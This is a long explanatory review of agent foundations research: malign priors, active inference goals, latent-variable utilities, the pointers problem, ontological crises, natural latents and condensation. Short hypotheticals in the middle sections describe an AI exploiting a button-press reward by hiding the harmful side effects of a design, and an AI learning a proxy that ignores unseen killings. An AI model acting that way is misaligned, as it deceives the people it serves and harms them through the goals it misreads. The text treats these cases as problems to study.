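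Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The other universe has to be simple, produce life early, and contain a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes and may have to coordinate with rivals trying to do the same. Moments that are both decisive and easy to specify also become rarer over time, so an agent that keeps seeing nothing odd should eventually conclude that nobody is interfering. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

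That estimate seems fair for any system someone could build, since it would use an approximation to which the argument may not apply. But changing the prior might not be enough to avoid the problem. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the problem depends little on the details of Solomonoff induction.

### Goals written as priors

In all these cases the prior describes what the agent expects, and its goal is a separate matter. Active inference, the theory that Da Costa and colleagues use, writes the goal itself as a probability distribution over outcomes. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, call it the preference distribution, P*. The more the agent should want to be in a state, the higher the probability P* gives it. For each future step of a plan, the agent calculates

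risk = Σ Q(s) × ln(Q(s) / P*(s)), summed over all states s

Here Q(s) is the probability that the plan will put the agent in state s at that step. The risk is zero if Q gives every state the same probability as P* does. The agent prefers plans with low risk and plans that would teach it something about its environment.

Evidence changes Q but not P*, so the effects of a good or bad choice of P* persist as the agent learns. Torresan and colleagues compare choosing P* to designing a reward function. If P* is proportional to the exponential of the reward, a state that is ten times as probable as another under P* has a reward about 2.3 units higher.

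One experiment compared four versions of P* on a 3-by-3 grid, where the agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right. A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one square. A soft goal spreads it out, giving more to squares closer to the target. Each kind of goal had either a separate target for every step along a route or only the final target. The agents did not know at first how their moves worked. Ten agents of each type played 200 episodes of five steps, choosing among 256 plans, six of which reached the corner.

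| | Soft goal | Hard goal |
|---|---|---|
| A target for every step | Slower to learn, with occasional failures after episode 17 | All ten agents succeed from episode 8 on |
| Final target only | At least 60% succeed in most episodes, after a sharp drop near episode 50 | Much the same, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

The drop near episode 50 occurs because, under a hard goal, the risk formula assigns more risk to being certain of landing on a wrong square than to having no idea where the agent will land. Suppose the goal gives the final square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The risk of a move is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 if the agent is certain of landing on a wrong square, 0.08 if it is certain of landing on the final square, and 1.9 if it gives every square a probability of 1/9. A familiar route that reaches the final square on its fourth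 move therefore has a total risk of 3 × 4.6 + 0.08 = 13.9, while four moves into the unknown have a total risk of 7.6. With a hard target for every step, the familiar route's total risk is only 0.3, far below that of the unknown moves.

Other parts of the agent's calculation lower the probability of unfamiliar plans, but not always by enough. The agents without step-by-step targets still succeeded fairly often because they chose the move whose possible plans had the highest total probability, rather than following the single most probable plan.

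The agents with a target for every step settled on one route and learned little about the rest of the grid. Those with only a final target made more mistakes but found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, though they did not test this.

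## Which variables a goal refers to

The agents in the grid experiment aimed for squares that their designers had listed in advance. Most human goals concern things that are harder to list or see. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives the example of people who want their spouse to be happy, and not just to look happy to them. The input to their utility function is a latent variable, the spouse's happiness, and a smile is only evidence about it. If they wanted the spouse only to look happy, the inputs would be observations.

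Suppose Ben thinks there is an even chance that his wife is happy today. She smiles at breakfast on 90% of mornings when she is happy and on 30% when she isn't, so a smile raises the probability to 0.75 and the lack of one lowers it to 0.125. If her happiness has utility 10 for Ben and her unhappiness 0, his expected utility is 7.5 when she smiles and 1.25 when she doesn't. If Ben simplified his goals by assigning those two utilities to smiling and not smiling, he should ask her to pose for a photograph every morning, because she always smiles for the camera and he would get 7.5 every time instead of his usual average of 5. If he cares about her happiness, the photograph gains him nothing, since a posed smile leaves the probability at one half.

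A utility function over observations can reproduce Ben's real choices only if the value of a smile depends on what he did to get it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the general method, which is to replace the reward of a hidden state with its expected value given everything the agent has seen and done. Every policy keeps the same expected utility, but these expected values depend on the agent's prior. If the agent later adopts a world model that its prior did not cover, it has to use the latent variable again to work out the value of a smile.

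### Comparing only what the options change

A goal about latent variables can cover far more than any agent could estimate. Ana may care about the happiness of billions of strangers, but she still has to pick a road this morning. As with ordering lunch, she needs only the difference in expected utility between her options. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, illustrates this with a utility function that is a sum of separate terms. Suppose Ana's has three:

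u = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃)

X₁ is the health of an aunt overseas, X₂ is the state of a forest Ana will never visit, and X₃ is the outcome of today's delivery. Her choice of road affects only X₃. After the frost, the pass was worth 5 and the valley 4, so

EU(pass) − EU(valley) = E[f₃(X₃) | pass] − E[f₃(X₃) | valley] = 5 − 4 = 1

If the other two terms have expected values of 60 and −20, the totals are 45 and 44. If they have expected values of 600 and 3, the totals are 608 and 607. The pass's total is 1 higher in both cases, so Ana doesn't have to estimate the other two terms.

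The shortcut works only if the terms are added together. If Ana's parcel contained her aunt's medicine, the value of a quick delivery would depend on how ill her aunt was, and Ana would have to consider the delivery and the illness together. The choice must also have no predictable effect on the other variables. Wentworth expects noise to make most such effects unpredictable, which is more plausible for a delivery driver than for a government choosing an energy policy.

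Because of the same cancellation, a passenger watching Ana choose a road can't tell whether she cares about the forest. She would choose the same road either way, so the passenger can learn only how she values deliveries.

### The pointers problem

The latent variables in an agent's world model feel to the agent like real things. Wentworth therefore calls them pointers, and asks what each one points to, if anything, in the physical world or in another agent's world model. This matters to an assistant trying to help someone, because the person's utility function depends on variables in the person's own world model. A better model may have no matching variables, but if the assistant uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong.

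Some latent variables have no counterpart in the world. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it's hard to say what an assistant should do. Wentworth doesn't think this is the usual case. "Tree" describes a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict what others are like, so even an alien with a very different world model could recognise the pattern. Research on natural latents and condensation tries to establish when agents will share such variables.

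Other variables exist only implicitly. Ana's model could generate a variable for the happiness of any stranger, but she has never thought about most strangers. Although she values the happiness of each of those strangers, an assistant that searched her mind for her estimate of how happy one of them is would not find one.

An agent's utility can also depend on variables that no available evidence can settle, even in hindsight. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would be upset if the engraver left our names off, but we might never find out. Similarly, even a perfect Bayesian reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

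An assistant that confuses people's values with their estimates could do great harm. Suppose an AI asks people to rank possible worlds by looking at pictures of them. They rank a world low if its pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but they can't object to killings the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. It could ask people to rank its possible actions instead, but this helps only if they can predict the results, and they may lack the time or a good model of the world. Some actions may not fit into their model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

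An AI can understand what people value without being motivated to promote it. Wentworth drew this distinction in answer to an early version of the argument that an AI trained on human language already knows what "happy" means, so people can point to their values in plain English. That argument has become much stronger since 2020, because language models now handle everyday concepts well. But if an AI's training rewards it whenever the user presses a button, it may know exactly what the user means by a good design for a fusion generator and still supply one with side effects that the user notices only after pressing the button. Someone still has to find the right variable and build the feedback around it. Plain English also doesn't help when a goal refers to ghosts, since the AI can understand the word perfectly and still have nothing to promote.

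### When an agent's own model changes

A single agent can face the same problem when it improves its world model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or things that a model contains. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a model based on quantum physics, the new model may have no atoms, and the agent's utility function then has no input.

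AIXI avoids such crises because its reward is one of its observations, which stay the same whatever model explains them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the outside world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

De Blanc's method works on finite state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The next state determines the probability of each observation. For each action x, a table Tˣ holds the transition probabilities, and a table A holds the observation probabilities. The old model has tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new model has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models use the same actions and observations.

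The agent needs a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then an average of old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U₀(s′), summed over all old states s′

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other. Translate a state of the new model into the old one, take an action there, and translate the result back. The probabilities should be close to those the new model gives directly. The models should also agree about observations. The agent therefore looks for the pair of maps that minimises

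Σ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where the sum runs over all actions x. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same formula that gave the risk in active inference, added up over all starting states. Only the structure of the models matters, so renaming the states changes nothing.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, but then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search from ten random starting points and took the best map it found. The last column below applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third of the four cells.

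| New cell | Old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as hoped, but this is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the right end. The other goal is harder because the third cell in a four-cell corridor is both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, which are different cells in a five-cell corridor. The map gives full utility to the cell next to the right end and about half to the cell two steps from the left end, which may or may not be what the designer wanted.

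De Blanc also reports that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This overstates the match, because the middle cell of the five returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent whose sensors or motors change. Because φ has to map every new state to something, the method would produce a utility function even for an agent that valued something nonexistent, such as ghosts. Wentworth wants a method that first determines whether a variable has a counterpart.

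### Defining the goal under every hypothesis

In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy proposes building the translation into the prior. Wentworth describes a person with one world model, which may be wrong. Kosoy argues that because people learn, it is better to treat the person's model as a prior over many hypotheses, with a utility function that makes sense under each of them.

The agent starts with an ontological model that never changes. This model has a set of states, a starting state, a reward r for each state, and rules for how actions lead to new states and observations. The rules are deliberately loose: for each state and action, they allow a whole set of probability distributions instead of fixing one. Every hypothesis in the prior is a refinement of this model. It has its own states, usually more detailed ones, and a map ι that assigns each of them to a state of the ontological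 model. The map must preserve the starting state, and the hypothesis's transitions must obey the loose rules once ι has translated them. The reward in any state s of any hypothesis is then

r(ι(s))

Suppose Ana's ontological model has two states, one where a parcel is intact and one where it is broken, and gives a reward of 1 for an intact parcel. A broken parcel stays broken, and an intact one survives each trip with a probability between 0.5 and 1. One hypothesis is that survival depends on the road, with a probability of 0.6 on rough roads and 0.95 on smooth ones. Another is that each trip adds at most one hidden crack, and the third crack breaks the parcel. Under this second hypothesis, ι maps zero, one or two cracks to "intact" and three to "broken". If a parcel with two cracks has a 70% chance of surviving the next trip, this hypothesis also fits the model's constraints. The hypotheses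 describe different physical processes, but Ana's reward is defined under both, so she can learn which is right without revising her goal.

However, Ana can never accept a hypothesis that breaks the rules, such as one where parcels repair themselves, so the designer must make the rules loose enough to fit the real world. Looser rules may also admit more hypotheses that predict the same observations but disagree about the reward. Kosoy leaves open how well an agent can learn in that situation.

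Kosoy's earlier article gives an extreme example, with two actions and only one possible observation. Under one hypothesis, the first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing. Under the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent never gets any evidence about which hypothesis is true. If it starts with even odds, it will average a reward of 1/2 per step forever, while an agent that knew the truth would get 1.

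Kosoy's remedy was to reward only differences that some experiment could detect. If two states lead to the same probabilities of observations whatever the agent does, they must have the same reward. Kosoy proves that, for any continuous reward function of this kind, some experiment gives an estimate, correct on average, of the reward at the moment the experiment began. The experiment itself may do damage. For example, an agent might use levers to make paperclips inside a closed box, where opening the shutter to look makes the machinery ruin the paperclips.

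A reward function defined on observations applies to any model that predicts observations, so it needs no translation between models. But it rules out some reasonable goals. For example, a robot bodyguard might destroy itself to save someone's life. If every observation after its destruction is the same, the reward for that future can't depend on whether the person survives. Kosoy considers several ways around this, including an adviser who helps the agent avoid irreversible mistakes, but leaves the proofs to future work.

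### Whose beliefs an assistant should use

In reply to Wentworth, Demski argues that an assistant should use the person's prior as well as their utility function. Suppose Ana drives for Ben, and they have the same utilities as before. After the frost, the pass is the better choice according to Ana's beliefs, and the valley is better according to Ben's. If Ana maximises Ben's utility using her own beliefs, she will take the pass, which Ben considers a bad gamble. Ben would expect a better result if she used his prior.

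Ana can still use what she knows. Suppose Ben's probability of 0.5 comes from a Beta(1, 1) prior over how often the pass is icy, and Ana has records of 1,000 mornings, 200 of them icy. Updating Ben's prior on these records gives a probability of about 0.2 for ice, so the pass is now the better choice under Ben's beliefs too. Demski makes the same point about an AI with a sophisticated world model. An assistant using a person's prior would trust the model if the person would trust it after seeing the evidence for it. Otherwise, the person has reason to reject plans that rely on the model. Demski concludes that learning what someone values includes learning their prior.

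Many people dislike this idea because human beliefs are full of mistakes. Demski answers that the assistant should use the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from the one their behaviour reveals. The same approach applies to ghosts. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to respond. For example, a society might justify most of its customs by saying that they make its ancestors happy. If its members stopped believing that their ancestors could be happy or sad, the assistant should learn how they would want to revise their values, instead of imposing a general formula like de Blanc's.

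Wentworth agrees that people's own views should decide cases like these, but expects a general method to work for most variables. Demski's proposal seems right about whose judgement should count, but it lacks a procedure for finding the prior someone would endorse.

Under the proposal, the assistant infers a person's prior and utility function from their behaviour, which requires assuming that the person acts nearly optimally by those standards. Kosoy asks how an assistant with the same prior and goals could then do much better than the person.

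Kosoy answers that the assistant can take different actions and make different observations from the person. It might have a thermometer on the pass, for instance. People also expect an AI to help by thinking better, and Kosoy accounts for this by treating a programmable computer as another piece of equipment. The assistant chooses which programs to run and observes their output, and this in effect gives it a richer set of hypotheses than the person has. This resolves the puzzle if the computer's output is informative under the person's prior.

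### Recovering a world model from behaviour

An assistant has to learn an agent's beliefs before it can use them. The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests a way to do this without looking inside the agent, because a policy that is competent at many multi-step goals contains a world model that an outsider can recover.

Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose p is the probability that Ana arrives late when she crosses the pass. She can achieve her goal either by opening with move a and then being late on the first crossing, or by opening with move b and then being on time for the first s crossings. A perfect agent's opening move reveals whether p is greater than (1 − p)ˢ.

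If p is 0.3, Ana prefers three punctual crossings to one late one, because 0.7³ is 0.343, which is more than 0.3. But she prefers one late crossing to four punctual ones, because 0.7⁴ is 0.240, which is less than 0.3. These two choices alone imply that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. As the goals get longer, the error of Cifuentes's full method shrinks in proportion to log n / n, compared with 1/√n for the original method.

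Both methods take the state variables as given. Richens and colleagues assume a finite list of states, all visible to the agent, with fixed transition probabilities and a possible route from every state to every other. They also define the agent's goals in terms of those states. The method recovers the transition probabilities between the listed states, but it cannot reveal that the agent divides up the world differently. If an investigator listed only "late" and "on time" as states, the recovered model would not include ice, even if Ana thought mostly about ice.

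Like observational data, the recovered probabilities may also not show which of two variables at the same moment causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can pursue new goals successfully without knowing which is the cause, but would need to know this to adapt to changes in the environment.

The standard theorem recovers the true probabilities, but an assistant needs the person's beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which the same procedure recovers the agent's own world model, assuming that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. This is closer to what Demski's assistant needs, but someone still has to supply the list of states.

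Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent that sees only part of its environment would have to learn about latent variables. Cifuentes proves that the probabilities are still recoverable, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is less surprising given that the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. The goals also have no deadline. In the proof, the best policy chooses its first move carefully and then moves at random, so only the first move reflects the agent's knowledge of the environment.

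Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. It is an open question how much of the world model could still be recovered in that case.

In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) propose that the states of an agent's environment emerge from the agent's goals as it interacts with the environment. Most models of learning assume instead that the agent knows the true states and has to learn the rewards. Amir and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a task in which rodents make choices guided by odours. On this view, two agents with different goals could divide the same environment into different states.

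## When two agents will find the same variables

Two agents can model an environment with different variables even when they agree on every prediction about it. Suppose Ana and Ben are rolling a die. Ana thinks it is either fair or loaded to land on six half the time, and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Ben's model lists the probability of a six after each possible record of earlier rolls, with no hidden variable. That probability is 1/3 on the first roll, 5/12 on the second if the first was a six, 7/24 if it wasn't, and so on.

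Ana arrives at the same numbers. A six raises her probability that the die is loaded to 3/4, so her probability of another six is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/6 = 5/12. No sequence of rolls can favour one model over the other. But only Ana could have the goal of throwing away loaded dice, because nothing in Ben's model represents whether a die is loaded. An assistant that modelled the die as Ben does would face the pointers problem if it tried to help her.

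The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of indeterminacy famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, contrast it with evidence that minds often converge on the same variables. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already narrowed down what it could mean. Neural networks seem to contain many human concepts, and networks trained by different people often represent things in similar ways. This is good evidence that shared variables are common, but it doesn't show when an agent can rely on them.

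### Two inductors in a bar

In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, Wentworth and Lorell pose the problem as a puzzle. A Solomonoff inductor visits a bar in a foreign country, points at an unfamiliar drink on another table and asks for one. The bartender, also a Solomonoff inductor, points at a drawing on the menu to check, and the customer says yes. The bartender then brings the kind of drink the customer expected.

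If a customer points at two of eight drinks and asks for "one of those", the two examples are far too few to identify which set of drinks the customer means. Eight drinks can form 256 different sets, and 64 of them contain both examples. The bartender might sort drinks by alcohol content while the customer sorts them by colour. A customer who pointed at a blue drink could then get a pink one of the same strength.

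Solomonoff induction, as usually defined, treats each program as a black box with no named variables. So any agreement between the inductors about kinds of drink has to come from a further rule about how they organise their programs.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's rule concerns a latent variable Λ and several parts of the world, X₁ to Xₙ, such as batches of rolls. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

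- Mediation: given the value of Λ, the parts are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out Λ.

A weaker version of redundancy requires only that, when any one part is dropped, the remaining parts still determine Λ. With two parts, the two versions are the same. Temperature is the standard example. A thermometer in any corner of a container of gas at equilibrium measures the temperature of the whole. Given that temperature, the motions of molecules in distant corners are unrelated.

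Few latents meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The entropy H(Λ | X) is the average number of bits it takes to specify Λ to someone who already knows X. It is 1 if Λ is a fair coin flip independent of X, and 0 if X determines Λ. The redundancy error ε_red is the largest entropy of the latent given any one part. The mediation error ε_med measures how much the parts still depend on one another given the latent. For two parts, it is the information they still share.

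Now take two latents over the same parts. If Λ satisfies mediation to within ε_med, and Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε_red, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In the simplest case, with two parts and no errors, each part determines Λ′, so the parts share that information. Λ accounts for all the information they share, so it must determine Λ′ too.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. By the translation theorem, Ana's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Ben's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

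If Ana's latent is natural, the inequality applies with Ben's latent as Λ and hers as Λ′. To prove the other direction, we can use the fact that Ben could choose X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also choose X₂. Ana's latent can be a function of his in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each can work out the other's from their own, apart from the errors.

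### Many rolls and few

We can test the conditions on the die by splitting the rolls into two equal batches. The batches are independent given whether the die is loaded, so Ana's latent satisfies mediation exactly. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about whether the die is loaded that remains after seeing one batch. When each batch is a single roll, this error is large, because a six raises the probability of a loaded die only from 0.5 to 0.75, and any other result lowers it only to 0.375.

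| Rolls in each batch | Uncertainty about the loading after one batch, in bits | Limit on the translation error, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | under 0.002 |

Ana's latent contains only one bit, so the theorem guarantees nothing with one roll in each batch, but it guarantees an almost perfect translation with 100 rolls in each. Ben still has no hidden variable, but his record of the first batch can serve as one, because it makes the second batch independent of everything else he knows about the first. He could work out from that record, with near certainty, whether the die is loaded.

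A bias that can take any value is harder, because no finite number of rolls determines it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side it was.

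For a die rolled 1,000 times, any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias roughly satisfies the weaker version of redundancy. But Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the number of parts, so they get a much better guarantee by treating the rolls as two blocks of 500.

Some of the things people value do worse on this test. Seeing whether his wife smiles at one breakfast reduces Ben's uncertainty about her happiness only from 1 bit to 0.70 bits. If her smiles at breakfast and supper were the only evidence, and supper was no more revealing, another agent could predict both perfectly without a variable that settled whether she was happy. A whole day of her behaviour would be much better evidence, and her happiness might then be close to a natural latent.

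A small error in bits can also hide a rare mistake. With an error of 0.011 bits, a translation of a yes-or-no variable can be wrong in one case out of a thousand. This hardly matters for prediction, but a utility function might give that one case enormous weight, and the theorem does not limit the resulting loss.

Natural latents do not always exist. Two parts have an exact one only if they are independent given some quantity that can be calculated from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect agents to use natural latents when they do exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts are related, so an agent that can pass on only a little information will tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that an agent can learn from any one part, so an agent that can't rely on any single input will tend to track it.

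The theorem is also relevant to de Blanc's problem of how to carry a goal over to a new world model. If the goal refers to a natural latent over two parts of the world, then any new model that makes the same predictions about those parts, and has latents that explain how they are related, contains the information the goal needs, though the agent still has to find it. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for goals like standing in the third cell of a corridor, unless at least two separate parts of the world would each reveal whether the agent was there.

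### Back to the bar

Wentworth and Lorell solve the puzzle of the bar by restating both conditions in terms of program length. A string of bits represents each drink. An inductor looks for one string, Λ, that applies to all the drinks, and a separate string of leftover details for each drink. The machine must rebuild each drink from Λ and that drink's details.

Mediation requires Λ and all the details together to be about as short as possible. Redundancy requires Λ and the details of any one drink together to be about as short as the shortest description of that drink. A string Λ that meets both conditions contains everything that more than one drink has in common, and nothing that any drink lacks. If two inductors each find such a string, a short program converts either string into the other.

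Suppose the bar sells only vodka. The bartender produces a new glass from their own Λ and some fresh random details. The customer's Λ is nearly equivalent, so it also describes the new glass well, and the customer gets a recognisable shot of vodka.

When there are several kinds of drink, the inductors try to sort the glasses into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and different groups share no information. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, because two glasses belong in the same group exactly when they share information. Pointing at one glass then identifies its group, and the drawing on the menu is only a check.

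This solves a much simplified version of the problem. Both inductors already represent the room as the same collection of glasses, which Wentworth and Lorell consider their worst simplification, and both use the same Turing machine. All the drinks are liquids in containers, so different groups share information unless both inductors treat such facts as background knowledge, and they would first have to agree on what that background is. Wentworth and Lorell guess that natural latents organise the background knowledge too, which would help, but they have not shown this.

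### Condensation

A natural latent applies equally to every part, but most concepts apply to some things and not others. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation covers whole systems of such latents. Demski (2025) contrasts it with compression in *Condensation*. A compressed file is short, but people usually have to unpack all of it to read any of it. The aim of condensation is to organise information so that answering a question requires reading as little as possible.

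Demski imagines an information desk with a fixed list of questions that visitors can ask. The clerks rely on notebooks, each tagged with one or more of the questions. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, those equations should have their own notebook, tagged with both subjects. When a visitor asks about both, the clerk then fetches that material only once.

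In the theory itself, the questions are the given variables and the notebooks are the latent variables. The contribution relation corresponds to the tags and specifies which latents contribute to which given variables. The latents that contribute to a given variable must together determine it. The cost of a set of questions Q, known as the conditioned score, is

cost(Q) = Σ H(Y | all latents broader than Y), summed over every latent Y that contributes to anything in Q

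A latent is broader than Y if it contributes to everything Y contributes to and more. The clerk always fetches the broader notebooks along with Y, so Y doesn't need to repeat their contents. The cost is at least H(Q), the entropy of the answers. If it equals H(Q) for every possible set of questions, the system is a perfect condensation.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a very small example in which a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal chances. This makes four bits, one for the topic and one for each word's choice within the topic. The table shows how many bits it takes to look up different words under Kirchner's three ways of storing this information and a fourth that puts everything in one latent.

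| Words asked about | Lowest possible cost | Each whole word separately | Everything in one latent | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Filing each whole word separately repeats the topic, so looking up two words means reading an extra bit. A single latent repeats nothing, but someone who wants one word has to read all four bits. If the topic is tagged with only two of the words, the third needs its own copy of the topic, and any question that involves both copies means reading more bits than necessary. Only the system that tags the topic with all three words keeps the number of bits read to the minimum for every question.

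### What the objectivity theorem guarantees

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem (Theorem 6.8 in the 2025 paper) states that agents who condense the same given variables well will have approximately equivalent latents. Kirchner explains that the agreement is cumulative, holding for each latent taken together with all the broader ones.

In the three-word example, Ana might record her second word with a bit that separates "cat" and "hammer" from "dog" and "saw". Ben might use a bit that separates "cat" and "saw" from "dog" and "hammer". Both systems are perfect condensations. Ana's bit alone gives no information about Ben's, but Ana's bit and the topic together determine it.

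When the condensations are imperfect, the theorem limits how uncertain someone can be about a latent in one system once they know a chosen collection of latents from the other. Two kinds of error add to this limit. One is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after observing certain groups of given variables. The other is any dependence between latents in the second system that the latents they have in common don't explain. A larger collection can reduce the uncertainty, but it makes the match less specific.

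In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) proposes conditions under which these errors stay small. The conditions are that the system has few latents, that each latent can be recovered from any large enough sample of the variables it contributes to, and that different groups of latents are nearly independent given the broader latents they share. If any two latents also contribute to sufficiently different sets of variables, the latents of two such systems should match one-to-one. Without this separation, a small set of latents in one system still determines each latent in the other.

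In Eisenstat's example, someone draws several dice from a bag of biased ones, and each observation is the total from rolling two of them. The latents are the dice's biases and the leftover details of each observation. A single observation reveals little about either die, but each die contributes to many observations. The system meets the conditions if the pairs vary enough that no two dice contribute to nearly the same set of observations. Eisenstat calls the example rather artificial and would like more natural ones.

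### How the two theories fit together

The topic in Kirchner's example is also a natural latent, since any single word is enough to identify it and the words are independent given the topic. Any exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation in the same way. The natural latent is tagged with every part, and each part has its own latent for the remaining details. Demski thinks natural latents leave out these details, while condensation includes them as latents too.

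Condensation can also describe concepts that come in layers. Suppose two three-word sentences are either both in English or both in French, and each sentence has its own topic. Every word reveals its sentence's language and topic. The six words have no natural latent, because a variable that makes them all independent must include both topics, and no single word reveals both. There is a perfect condensation, which tags the language with all six words, each topic with the three words of its sentence, and each remaining choice with a single word. If the parts are the two sentences instead of the six words, the language is a natural latent.

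Both theories assume that the agents already share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and aim to prove that the agents will then also share more abstract concepts (Demski 2026, *Condensation and relevance*). The agents need to agree that these variables exist, but the variables don't have to be directly observable. Wentworth and Lorell also require the agents to assign the same probabilities to the variables.

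This assumption is weaker than that of Richens and colleagues, who needed a complete list of states to recover a world model from behaviour. But if Ana thinks in terms of mornings and Ben in terms of individual snowflakes, neither theory applies until they find some variables in common.

Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would prefer a theory of what agents can have in common that doesn't assume one correct representation. But Demski notes that the mathematics of condensation also gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to equivalence.

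### Words that don't translate

The theorems guarantee that one agent's latents contain the information in another's, but a single variable in one agent's model may correspond to a complicated function of several in the other's. The theorems therefore allow for words in one language that have no equivalent in another. Suppose Ana's dialect has one word for ice hidden under fresh snow. Ben can translate it with a phrase, provided his model keeps track of both ice and snow.

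The guarantee fails if Ben's latents don't explain the parts of the world that the word is about, or if the word doesn't refer to a natural latent. In condensation, the latents can also contain information beyond the given variables. Demski sees this as an advantage because a new concept doesn't have to be definable in terms of old ones. It also makes translation harder, since Ben can't necessarily define Ana's new concept in terms of the variables they already share. Wentworth and Lorell say that even when a translation exists, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

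### Different questions, different concepts

An agent's choice of given variables affects which latents it finds. Suppose the given variables are single flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The version of condensation that uses probabilities finds a latent for the bias. The version that uses program lengths finds none, as Demski points out, because recording a flip takes a whole bit even if the coin lands heads 99% of the time. The bias becomes worth recording only if each given variable is a run of several flips, since a run of ten heads is then common enough to be given a short code. Demski considers this a blemish and suggests that symbols that count as different lengths might fix it, but has not worked out the details.

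Kirchner found the same dependence while testing the cost formula on features extracted from language models. In eight-word samples from the openings of children's stories, with each word position as a given variable, the best feature detected "once upon a time there was a". In random passages from the web, no method found features that meaningfully reduced the amount of reading. Kirchner attributes this to word position meaning little in a random passage, and suggests that grammatical units such as phrases might have worked better.

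Another of Kirchner's experiments used artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no facts that eight variables shared in different combinations. A sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, got 86% of the way to the score of the true answer. But when the hidden fact was which of 50 words had come first, it scored worse than principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which the data vary most. The scoring formula therefore responds to real differences in structure. Kirchner did not test the objectivity theorem itself, which would require checking whether two systems with good scores contain the same concepts.

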